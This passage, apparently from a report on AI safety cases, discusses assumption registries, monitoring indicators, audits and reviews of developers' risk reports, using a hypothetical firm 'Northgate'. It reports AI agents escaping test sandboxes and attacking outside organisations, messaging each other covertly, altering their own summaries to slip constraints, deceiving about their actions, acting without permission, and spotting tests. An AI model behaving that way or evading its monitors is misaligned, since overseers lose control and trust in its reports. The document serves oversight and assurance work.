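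*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies this distinction to Google DeepMind's argument that its models lacked the abilities needed for scheming. The company called the defeaters it had found important but said the case would hold in the near future. The reviewers assumed that it had judged the residual risk acceptable. In their view, nobody can accept the residual risk of a case whose defeaters are still unmitigated. They also recommend that reviewers estimate that risk before reading the developer's figure, so that the figure doesn't influence their estimate.

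*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) is more tolerant of open defeaters. It builds on the same Google DeepMind argument and includes a table of defeaters, some of which are still open. According to the paper, an open defeater shows where the case needs more work and doesn't mean that the case will fail. It adds that many of the defeaters would be fatal to an argument based only on what the model can't do, but matter less here because the case also relies on control measures.

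That defence works for some entries but not for the most worrying one. The claim is that agents under oversight can't cause harm unless they are as stealthy as top human experts, and the defeater is that an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond, even if they can see what it is doing. The table lists this defeater as "acknowledged, unresolved", with a rating of "high". Because the doubt is about oversight, relying on control measures doesn't make it less important. An open entry like this is reasonable in a draft, but a developer shouldn't release a model based on the case until someone has resolved the doubt or explicitly accepted the risk.

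### Four kinds of situation

Carmakers have a standard for hazards that nobody has identified yet, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers harm from a driving system that has no fault but isn't good enough for the situation, as when a camera mistakes a picture of a person on a van for a real person. The standard divides situations by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Northgate might divide its own situations as follows.

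| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A customer asks for help with a firewall setting | An attacker requests attack code as part of a role-play |
| Unknown | A harmless use that Northgate never considered | An attack that nobody at Northgate has imagined |

Engineers make known unsafe situations safer by improving the design or restricting where the system operates. They search for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and long test drives, and each discovery moves a situation into the "known" row. The standard requires them to argue that the risk from hazards they haven't found is acceptably low, but not to find every hazard.

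Test drives can support that argument because a car on ordinary roads meets unlisted situations about as often as its future owners will. But RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

For a general-purpose model, the division is useful mainly because it separates work on known risks from the search for new ones. Northgate could spend its whole budget on attacks it already knows about and never look for others. A developer that plans for both has to reserve some time for open-ended searching.

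The standard's other methods transfer less well. A carmaker can limit a system to motorways in dry weather, but Northgate's model accepts almost any request from anyone with a free account. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding "contextual doubt" to the categories in Assurance 2.0, to cover outside conditions that affect safety but that the developer doesn't control. They compare it to doubt about the conditions in which a driving system can operate safely. Northgate sets very few limits on how its model is used, so most of the model's context is open to doubt.

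ISO 21448 also excludes cyberattacks and deliberate abuse, which are Northgate's main concern. Unlike rain, an attacker looks for a camera's weak spots. The four boxes also don't show how many scenarios each contains, so after finding ten new attacks, Northgate can't tell whether ten or ten thousand remain.

### Estimating what has not turned up

Statisticians can sometimes use how often rare items appear in a record to estimate how much the record is missing. Alan Turing developed the idea during the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate gives the probability that the next item will be of a type not yet seen.

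Suppose that during a trial of its previous model, Northgate recorded 400 cases in which users got past the safeguards. Its staff sorted these failures into types and found 12 types that appeared only once. The estimate is

chance that the next failure is of a new type ≈ types seen once ÷ all failures = 12/400 = 3%

We can see why this works by removing one failure from the record. Its type would be new to someone who had seen the other 399 only if that type appeared once in the full record. Repeating this for each of the 400 failures gives a new type 12 times.

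The algebra gives the same result. If type i makes up a share p<sub>i</sub> of all failures, the chance that it is absent from n independent failures is (1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup>. The expected share belonging to unseen types is therefore the sum of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n</sup> over all types. The expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by n, is the sum of p<sub>i</sub>(1 − p<sub>i</sub>)<sup>n−1</sup>. The two sums are almost equal when n is large.

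If another eight types appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation gives the 3% estimate a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 5.6%. Even at 3%, the chance that none of the next 100 failures is of a new type would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%, so Northgate should expect at least one new type among them.

The estimate also depends on how staff sort the failures. If they treat every unusual role-play as a separate type, they might find 60 types that appear once, which would raise the estimate to 15%. Grouping all role-plays together would lower it. Northgate should set its sorting rules before anyone counts. The estimate doesn't measure how harmful a new type would be, and it doesn't include failures that nobody noticed.

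### Why the estimate breaks down

The 3% applies only if the next failure comes from the same source and in the same way as the earlier ones. Northgate's repairs break this condition. Suppose they prevent 90% of failures of known types but none of unknown types. Of every 1,000 failures that would have happened without the repairs, 970 would have been of known types, and 97 of these remain. All 30 failures of unknown types remain. Unknown types now make up 30 of 127 failures, or 24%, even though the total has fallen by 87%.

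Attackers make the estimate even less reliable. When their usual method stops working, they look for another, and they may choose one because Northgate hasn't seen it. Copying can also make the estimate too low. If 200 of the 400 failures came from one published prompt, those copies enlarged the record without adding much information. Counting them as one failure would leave 201 failures and double the estimate to about 6%.

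A new model can also fail in ways that were impossible for earlier models. For example, a model that could only write text could not have used a stolen password to enter another system. The number of failure types seen only once in that model's record is therefore no basis for estimating how common such failures will be in the new model.

If the estimate is high, Northgate still has good evidence that its list of attacks is incomplete, and a reason to keep looking. But a low estimate for an old model is poor evidence that the list is complete for a new one.

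### A dissent and a list of remaining risks

AI developers have acknowledged this problem for years. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, made the search for "unknown unknowns" one of its five elements. MIRI, a research institute that is highly critical of AI developers, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that this was only a passing mention. MIRI compares AI development to crossing a minefield, where people have to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they still can't detect. In its view, most frameworks do best at the first of these.

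OpenAI proposed more specific steps on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The document calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines don't cover release, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, so they would not apply directly to Northgate's decision.

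One item is a written dissent. The Chinese-language article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, reports that a team member who did not write the safety case must look for holes in the finished version and assess the risk independently, and that the training team must then respond. The blogger thezvi lists it as "Dissents (pre-mortems)". In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and explain what went wrong, which makes it easier to raise doubts that might otherwise seem disloyal.

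Writing a dissent takes little effort and can uncover some of what the authors missed. It would probably work better if the dissenter listed possible failures before reading the case, for the same reason that outside reviewers should estimate residual risk first. But a colleague who uses the same tools and has seen the same incidents is likely to miss many of the same things. At Northgate, someone who had investigated real break-ins might find more than another member of the evaluations team.

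Another item concerns the completeness of residual risk. In response, thezvi says only that he continues to worry about "the enumeration pattern". He doesn't explain the worry there, but the difficulty with enumeration is that a developer can address every risk on its list and mistakenly conclude that it has addressed all the risk. A more capable model is more likely to find a route to harm that the list omits. thezvi praises the guidelines as a good list to aim for, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

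OpenAI doesn't appear to have replied to him directly. It comes closest in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), where it says it has introduced safety cases and now relies on several layers of protection. The company believes frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its sandboxes, the closed environments where models train.

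Access restrictions depend less on a list of known risks. Cutting the internet connection blocks every attack that needs it, including attacks nobody has imagined, whereas a filter blocks only what its designers thought of. But restrictions can also have gaps nobody has listed. In September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Northgate also can't use this approach for a public release, because it has no control over what users do with the answers.

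### Recording unknowns for AI agents

An AI agent can change the records that people use to judge its work. In *Accountable partial understanding*, Dykstra (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that repairs a security flaw, writes the tests for its own repair and summarises the results for a human reviewer. The tests may pass because they check only what the agent changed.

Dykstra accepts that nobody will fully understand such systems and asks how an organisation can be accountable for what it doesn't understand. Under the proposal's six conditions, the organisation must state the scope and assumptions of each claim, keep evidence that others can inspect, name who is responsible, record what remains unknown, give people information they can act on, and update all of this as the system changes.

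An entry for a residual unknown must name an owner and the claim the unknown affects, and it must be able to trigger a response. Northgate's question about split jobs would be listed under claim G4, with the monitoring lead as its owner. If investigators found a real case of a split job, the entry would trigger tighter limits on new accounts.

The proposal also covers invalidation, which occurs when a change such as a new model, an edited prompt or a missing log makes earlier evidence or approval out of date. Dykstra suggests that auditors introduce such changes deliberately and measure "invalidation latency", the time the organisation takes to notice that its earlier understanding no longer applies. Suppose Northgate secretly replaces its classifier in a drill and staff take six days to mark G4 as unsupported. If the monitor handles 50 misuse attempts a day, the same delay in real use would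 mean that a classifier nobody had tested judged 300 attempts.

Much of this overlaps with an assumption registry, but the latency measure is a useful addition because it tests whether anyone uses the registry. Dykstra is also right that an agent shouldn't control the tests, logs or list of unknowns that people use to judge it.

The proposal is less convincing as protection against risks nobody has listed. Dykstra says that the register of unknowns is partial, and the drills have the same limitation because auditors can introduce only the changes they think of. A company could respond quickly in every drill and still miss a kind of change that no drill included. Dykstra gives three hypothetical examples and treats measurement as an open problem, so it is too early to say how well the method works in practice.

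One of Dykstra's rules, that an agent's authority should shrink as the evidence about it gets thinner, could help even when nobody knows what has gone wrong. If a security agent's logs stop arriving, for example, the agent could lose permission to make lasting changes to a firewall even before anyone finds out why the logs stopped. People in the organisation would have to set these limits in advance, including which permissions an agent should lose and how much evidence must be missing before it loses them.

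## Keeping a registry true as models and conditions change

Northgate checked every entry in its registry before it released the model. Since then, attackers have had time to experiment, customers have connected the model to new tools, and the misuse classifier's supplier has been working on a new version. Any of these could make an entry false even though its text hasn't changed. Scheduled reviews catch some of these failures, but an assumption can fail the day after a review.

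Engineers keep revising a dynamic safety case with data from the system in use. Denney, Pai and Habli proposed the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015). They divided the work into identifying uncertainties, monitoring them, analysing the data and responding. They wanted engineers to recompute their confidence before an accident made it necessary.

### Indicators and their limits

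UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, gives engineers safety performance indicators to monitor. Each is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim in the safety case. The share of planted misuse attempts that the classifier flags is one example, because it should be at least 90% under assumption A4. The number of requests Northgate's model refuses each day is an ordinary performance indicator, because no claim fails if it rises.

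The standard distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of accidents, from leading indicators, which give earlier warning, such as the number of times a system was unsure what it saw. Northgate could count confirmed attacks that used its model, but only after the harm had happened, and it would never learn of many attacks. For severe misuse, it has to rely mostly on leading indicators.

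Under UL 4600, a breach of the threshold indicates that the claim is false, which is too strong for a small sample, where a breach may be due to chance. Suppose Northgate plants 100 misuse attempts a week. The next table compares two limits, using the classifier's 93% result from its original test.

| Limit | False alarms if the classifier still flags 93% | Average time to notice a fall to 88% | Average time to notice a fall to 80% |
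|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90 flagged | About 5 a year | 1.5 weeks | 1 week |
| Fewer than 85 flagged | About 1 in 12 years | 7 weeks | 1.1 weeks |

The higher limit catches a small decline much sooner, but staff have to investigate about five false alarms a year. Northgate can use both limits. Below 90, the monitoring lead investigates within two days. Below 85, the company restricts access before investigating.

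### One breach from start to finish

Suppose the supplier replaces version 4 of the classifier with version 5 and forgets to give the agreed 30 days' notice. Northgate's registry lists the supplier's version as a dependency, D1, with the version number as its indicator, so the supplier manager gets an alert the same day. All the evidence for A4 concerns version 4, so A4 has lost its support before anyone has seen version 5 miss an attack. In that week's test, version 5 flags only 81 of 100 attempts, which is below both limits.

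The registry shows that A4 supports G4, the claim that monitoring catches what the safeguards miss. Northgate marks G4 as unsupported, along with its main claim, G1, which relies on G4. The claims about the model's abilities and its refusals keep their status, so Northgate doesn't repeat the tests behind them.

Northgate first switches to its reserve classifier and limits the number of hacking tasks that new accounts can run. Meanwhile, its staff test version 5 on 500 new attempts. It flags 440, or 88%, with a lower bound of about 85%. They can either adjust the classifier and test it again on fresh attempts, or weaken A4 to "at least 85%". The weaker version allows 50% more misuse attempts to go unflagged, so a reviewer would have to decide whether G1 still holds.

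If neither repair works within 14 days, Northgate closes free access to the model. It should write down that deadline before release, for the same reason it fixes its limits in advance. If the limits weren't fixed, a team under pressure could lower the limit to 80 and record that the classifier had passed.

Choosing the right indicator is harder than following the procedure. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, describe Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's approach, which is to start from possible challenges to a claim and identify what evidence from operation would support each one. For A4, one challenge is that attackers have changed their methods. Planting the same attempts every week would not reveal this, so Northgate has to keep adding new ones.

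### Automating the updates

Cârlan and colleagues applied these ideas to general-purpose models in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024). They propose a management system that helps developers write a safety case and then revise it, partly automatically, as the model changes. It combines safety performance indicators with what they call checkable safety arguments, which link claims to the current state of the AI system so that software can test whether the claims still match it. At Northgate, such a check might compare the model version named in the test report with the version in service and raise an alarm if they differ.

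Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the approach on the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues. They still consider the correctness of the initial argument paramount, particularly for the most severe risks. This is an important limit, because a system can keep an argument up to date without correcting flaws it had from the start.

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) works out the links in more detail for a robot that inspects a nuclear store. Each monitored assumption has an identifier that connects the safety case to the robot's logs. The software would mark a claim as "reopened" if a monitor detected a breach or confidence in the claim fell below a set level. After a change to the robot, an impact analysis would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and estimates of the cost of new evidence would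 help engineers decide what to repair first. The "uncertain" category serves the same purpose as Northgate's "unsupported".

Only the design stage of the method has been built so far. When an engineer saves a changed specification, the software reruns a mathematical analysis and rewrites the matching part of the argument, but the engineer still adds the monitoring links by hand. Part of the method also depends on the robot being simple. In one published check, the robot's safety controller has only 209 states, so a computer can examine every one. Nobody can check a large language model this way, and repeating the tests used instead takes a lot of computing and expert time.

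Lee and colleagues identify further obstacles: live data can produce more evidence than people can assess, automatically revising an argument takes a lot of computation, and the field has no shared standards for the tools. Language models can draft parts of a safety case, but Lee and colleagues expect people to check the drafts because the models do not reliably write accurate text or cite evidence that readers can trace.

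False alarms also become more frequent as a registry grows. If Northgate had 100 entries, each with a weekly indicator that gave a false alarm 1% of the time, about 63% of weeks would have at least one false alarm. Real alarms may be just as hard to keep up with. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* cites a September 2026 Axios report on the two companies' incidents, most of which had caused no real-world harm. A developer can't reopen its safety case for each of tens of thousands of incidents, so it needs a rule for grouping them by the assumption they threaten.

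For systems that are updated often, one of Lee and colleagues' templates compares each version with the last. It requires "no statistically significant degradation" on safety tests, which a system can meet too easily when the test is small. Suppose the old classifier flagged 465 of 500 attempts and a new one flags 90 of 100. The fall from 93% to 90% isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a fall of about eight percentage points. Northgate should instead decide how large a fall it can tolerate, then run enough tests to rule out a larger one.

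Developers sometimes find that a successor model is worse. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about what it had done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI withheld the model. A safety case that carried over the earlier model's results would have missed both problems.

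### Belief, disbelief and uncertainty

An indicator that can only pass or fail doesn't show whether confidence in a claim is slowly growing or shrinking. Herd and Heinemann track this with subjective logic, which splits an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three always add up to 1. After r observations in favour of the claim and s against it,

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

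Uncertainty is 1 with no observations and shrinks as data accumulate. The 2 is the usual weight given to ignorance, and a larger weight would make uncertainty shrink more slowly.

Herd and Heinemann use the example of a program that detects traffic cones for a self-driving car. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. If it had found 22 cones and missed one, the success rate would have been nearly the same, but belief would have been 0.88 and uncertainty 0.08. They then add uncertainty by hand because the test data may have flaws that the formula doesn't account for.

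In operation, each update uses the results from a window of ten video frames. A frame counts against the claim if the program misses at least half of the nearby cones. The update first adds the window's results to the earlier evidence, then penalizes any failures by moving some belief directly to disbelief.

Northgate could use this for its claim that the monitor reads every conversation. Each day, staff compare the monitor's log with a separate count from the servers, and the day is good if the two match. Suppose a trial produced 18 good days and no bad ones. Suppose also that the penalty moves a share of belief equal to the disbelief calculated from the latest window alone.

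| Evidence | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of 18 good days | 0.900 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 10 more good days | 0.933 | 0 | 0.067 |
| Next window, 7 good days and 3 bad, before the penalty | 0.875 | 0.075 | 0.050 |
| The same window after the penalty | 0.656 | 0.294 | 0.050 |
| 10 more good days | 0.725 | 0.235 | 0.040 |

The window with three bad days has a disbelief of 3/12, so the penalty moves a quarter of the belief. Counting the days without a penalty would have reduced belief only from 0.933 to 0.875. After the penalty, belief takes 100 consecutive good days to return to 0.9.

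Herd and Heinemann chose this behaviour because a violation calls for prompt action, while a period without violations is only weak evidence of safety. They acknowledge that the rule departs from Bayes' rule. Northgate could use the result of 0.656 to decide when to investigate, but shouldn't treat it as a probability when calculating confidence in its whole argument.

The starting figures also need care, because the formula turns the cone detector's success rate into belief in a claim about its performance, which is a different quantity. If Northgate's classifier flags 465 of 500 attempts, the formula gives a belief of 0.926 whether the claim is that it flags at least 90% of attempts or at least 95%. With no strong view beforehand, the first claim has about a 99% probability of being true and the second about 2%. Northgate avoids this by first deciding whether each day met the requirement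 and then counting days.

The method has so far run only in simulation, where the true number of cones is known. Northgate doesn't know how many real attacks it missed, so it must rely on planted ones. The method also assumes that one window's results don't depend on another's, which is doubtful if an attacker finds a gap and keeps using it. A long quiet period would then raise belief in the monitor even though it had stopped working.

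An incident at OpenAI supports Dykstra's warning that agents can change the records people use to judge them. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased model that altered the summaries it used to continue its work, so that it could disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 instances of this. An indicator based on those summaries could have shown good behaviour throughout.

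### What makes developers look again

Under the EU Code, a signatory must update its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risk. This can happen when a condition that the signatory itself listed is met. The Code's other examples include further training, new tools, new uses, and a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. An accident at one company should therefore prompt its competitors to check their own reports. If the signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish updating the report before making the change available.

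This rule would cover the failure of Northgate's classifier if the failure weakened the justification enough. But a signatory has to notice the failure before it has grounds to believe the justification has weakened. Without an indicator, it might not notice until the Code's six-month review for the most capable models.

Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months and revises them between editions. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* notes that Anthropic updated its February 2026 report on 26 May, the day version 3.3 of its scaling policy took effect. A fixed schedule ensures that people review assumptions that have no indicator, such as whether the company has considered every important kind of harm, but it is too slow for changes such as a supplier's software update.

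OpenAI's September guidelines work on a much shorter timescale, but only for reinforcement learning. Under them, a developer would pause a training run if a newly discovered problem could invalidate its safety case. According to The Indian Express, the guidelines recommend live monitoring that catches as many misaligned actions as possible, with urgent alerts that reach a person on call and automatically pause the affected run. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

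Pausing on every alert would mostly interrupt harmless actions. Suppose one action in 100,000 is misaligned, and a monitor catches 99% of these but wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000. In a million actions, it would raise about 10 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI's system partly deals with this by having automated investigators examine the full sequence of events after a first alert. The developer then depends on those investigators not to dismiss the 10 true alarms.

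Two other recommendations protect the indicators. Developers should track whether models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds at which a run must stop. These thresholds limit one of the hardest assumptions in any safety case, that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. Developers should also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning during training. If graders rewarded reasoning that looked harmless, the model might learn to hide its intentions, and its reasoning would no longer be a useful warning.

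In its November statement, OpenAI extends safety reviews to every stage of a model's life. It now requires one before a model moves from research to use by its own staff, and another before outside release. During training, when the company knows less about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. After release, alignment and controls on the whole system become more important. An assumption that hardly mattered during training may therefore become essential later. Each registry entry would need a new rating at each stage, even if no indicator had passed its limit.

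Indicators cover only the assumptions someone has listed, so staff also need a way to raise other concerns. ITPro reports that any OpenAI employee can now flag misaligned behaviour for investigation and ask the company to publish it. Technical staff decide whether to publish. Northgate could similarly let any employee reopen a claim, provided only a reviewer could close it.

### When test environments were not isolated

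Developers test models on dangerous tasks in closed environments, assuming that nothing a model does there can affect anyone outside. In July 2026, that assumption failed publicly at two companies. OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* adds that Meta has reported similar incidents.

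The failure at OpenAI undermined the validity of the test results as well as the claim that testing was harmless. Tom's Hardware reports that the agents were looking for answers to the benchmark, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Either way, their scores would no longer have measured what the test was meant to. A registry entry for isolation should therefore list both the safety of the test and the validity of its results among the claims that depend on isolation.

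OpenAI had also assumed that its agents were isolated from one another. Tom's Hardware reports that the company found the agents had been leaving each other messages since May. Isolation from the internet and isolation from other agents need separate registry entries, because different people and tools would check them.

No indicator at OpenAI appears to have detected the failure in time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The messages had begun about two months earlier. Anthropic's problem began three months before it became public.

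In August, OpenAI said it had used its two-week pause in reinforcement learning to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold while using smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

The assumption failed again on 20 September, when an OpenAI model in training reached an outside chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware, an alert came within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop didn't work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. Monitoring had improved greatly since July, but OpenAI was also relying on the automatic stop, which needed its own registry entry, with regular drills as the indicator.

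OpenAI has since changed the assumption itself. Its November statement says the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that a new mechanism can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command.

A 35-second stop would be a huge improvement on two and a half hours, but that is how the system should perform, and the automatic stop in September was presumably also expected to work. Repeated drills on real training runs would be better evidence. OpenAI's continuous tests of whether its own models can escape are also a useful indicator, because an escape during testing would reveal a failure of isolation before an actual incident did.

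American agencies have turned some of these lessons into voluntary guidance. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices, published in October 2026, for incidents in which AI agents undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, developers should define what each agent may do and have a shutdown policy for when the monitors stop working. They can also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has reached somewhere it shouldn't be.

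The rules for restarting are especially useful for keeping a registry. Before agents resume work, developers should confirm that monitoring, logging, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work, and senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable. The incident may have weakened the assumptions that these safeguards work. Northgate should apply the same rules after its classifier fails, and check all of G4 before marking it as supported again.

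### Anthropic's reports from 2025 to 2026

Anthropic's reports on the risk of sabotage by its models show how an argument can change over several generations. The pilot report, published in October 2025, mainly concerned Claude Opus 4. Anthropic judged that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing to a later catastrophe. It was moderately confident that Opus 4 had no consistent dangerous goals, and that the model couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without detection. Anthropic considered neither point sufficient, so it also examined individual ways sabotage might occur.

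Better training might make the first assumption more secure in later models, but the second becomes harder to defend as models grow more capable. A developer that can no longer rely on a model's inability to sabotage its work has to rely more on monitoring and on evidence about the model's goals. The February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6 still described the risk as very low. A rating can therefore stay the same while the argument for it changes substantially. Readers would notice such changes more easily if each report listed the assumptions it had kept, revised and dropped.

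Anthropic later raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, to "low" for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September. Between the two releases, the company disclosed that its test environments had failed to contain three earlier models. Those failures would be a good reason to have less confidence in containment for any model, while greater capability would be a separate reason to raise the rating for Opus 5.5. The two reasons call for different responses, because better isolation would address the containment failures but might do little about the risk from greater capability.

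The words also don't show how much the risk changed. It would have risen tenfold if "very low" meant one chance in 10,000 and "low" meant one in 1,000, but only slightly if the ratings stood for 0.9 and 1.1 in 1,000, just below and just above the cutoff. Anthropic could make future changes easier to interpret by giving a range for each rating and naming the assumption that caused the change.

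## Independent audit of assumptions and margins

The people who keep Northgate's registry also decide when a claim counts as supported again, and most of them would like the model to stay on the market. Even if they are honest, they may judge an assumption too leniently when the release depends on it. An outside auditor has less reason to be lenient but knows much less about the model. The value of an audit therefore depends on what the company lets the auditor see and what it asks them to judge.

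### Procedure and truth

Northgate's auditor can make five checks.

| Check | How the auditor does it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The list of assumptions is complete | Writes a separate list before reading Northgate's | Assumptions that neither of them thought of |
| The evidence supports each assumption | Repeats some of the tests and reads the raw results | Whether the tests resemble real attacks |
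| Northgate fixed its margins before it knew the results | Compares a dated copy of the action level with the test logs | Whether the margins are wide enough |
| Reviews happened when they were due | Compares the due dates with the record of each review | Whether the reviewers looked hard |
| The history shows every change | Compares the registry with older copies | Whether the changes were justified |

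An auditor with the right files can almost completely verify procedural matters such as dates, reviews and changes. Northgate could even prove when it set its action level without revealing the figure at the time. Before testing, it would send the auditor a cryptographic hash of the registry, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor would have to count the hashes, because a company that sent hashes of ten versions could later produce whichever version suited its results.

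Nobody can certify that a list of assumptions is complete, but the overlap between two independently written lists can be used to estimate roughly how many assumptions both have missed. Suppose Northgate's full registry has 40 assumptions, and the auditor independently writes down 30, of which 24 are in the registry. Northgate found 24/30, or 80%, of the auditor's assumptions. If it found the same share of all assumptions, the total is 40/0.8 = 50. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The true number of missing assumptions is probably higher, because both sides tend to find the obvious ones and overlook the obscure ones.

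An auditor needs more than files to check that an assumption is true. A1, for example, assumes that attackers can get at most 1.5 times the measured horizon. The auditor can confirm from the files that Northgate's second team got 1.3 times, but would need access to the model, skilled staff and several weeks to find out whether a determined attacker could get 3 times. A company can follow every rule in its policy and still be wrong about A1. The audit report should therefore give separate verdicts on whether the company followed its procedure and whether its assumptions are true, since readers may otherwise take "Northgate followed its policy" to mean that the model is safe.

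### The adviser who didn't read the reports

In September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably reached a hot duct after mid-air refuelling. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, the *Nimrod Review* (2009), and concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

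BAE Systems prepared the safety case but left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the work and didn't disclose how many hazards remained. The Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, to catch such failures. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to a critical meeting and signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. The number of open entries in the hazard log should have been enough to stop the sign-off.

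Haddon-Cave also blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe that, and their adviser, will treat a safety case as paperwork. To make QinetiQ's failure harder to repeat, Northgate could require its auditor to begin the report with the number of open entries and a list of the documents the auditor has read.

### What METR found at Anthropic

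Anthropic has let METR examine several of its risk reports in much more depth than QinetiQ examined BAE's safety case. Anthropic published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with an internal review and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). For METR's review, Anthropic gave a small team the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review and a shared channel for questions.

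METR also listed the assumptions it expected to rely on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, that the model had no important features METR didn't know about, and that training hadn't made the model's written reasoning look misleadingly innocent.

One of these questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible. The problem came to light because METR could follow up on the answer, whereas a procedural check would have recorded only that Anthropic had given one.

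METR wanted to interview Anthropic employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, to check whether they would describe the same facts, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That interview revealed no substantial inconsistencies. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much effective compute had grown between models. It also couldn't publish Anthropic's answers, so the public knows which assumptions METR asked about but not which ones Anthropic confirmed.

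METR agreed that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low. Its main objection was that the model might reason about misaligned goals without writing that reasoning down. It also asked Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if that evidence were wrong. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones, mostly because Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues.

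METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions and sent it a draft after two weeks. METR again agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it was "uncertain" about one of the four main supporting claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's alignment assessment. METR thought the model could probably recognise artificial test scenarios, and it knew of some mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

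METR also noticed that the 2026 report omitted an assumption listed in the 2025 report, that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale. The 2026 report's argument about sabotage inside other AI companies would be much weaker if this assumption were false. An auditor comparing the two lists would see the omission at once, but someone reading only the new report probably wouldn't. METR raised the point in its draft and again after Anthropic had revised the report.

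Anthropic's revision resolved two significant issues and six minor ones. In a second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that models trained with Anthropic's current methods are unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR (2026) still recommends its review of the original version. That seems right, because the original shows what Anthropic's own checks had missed.

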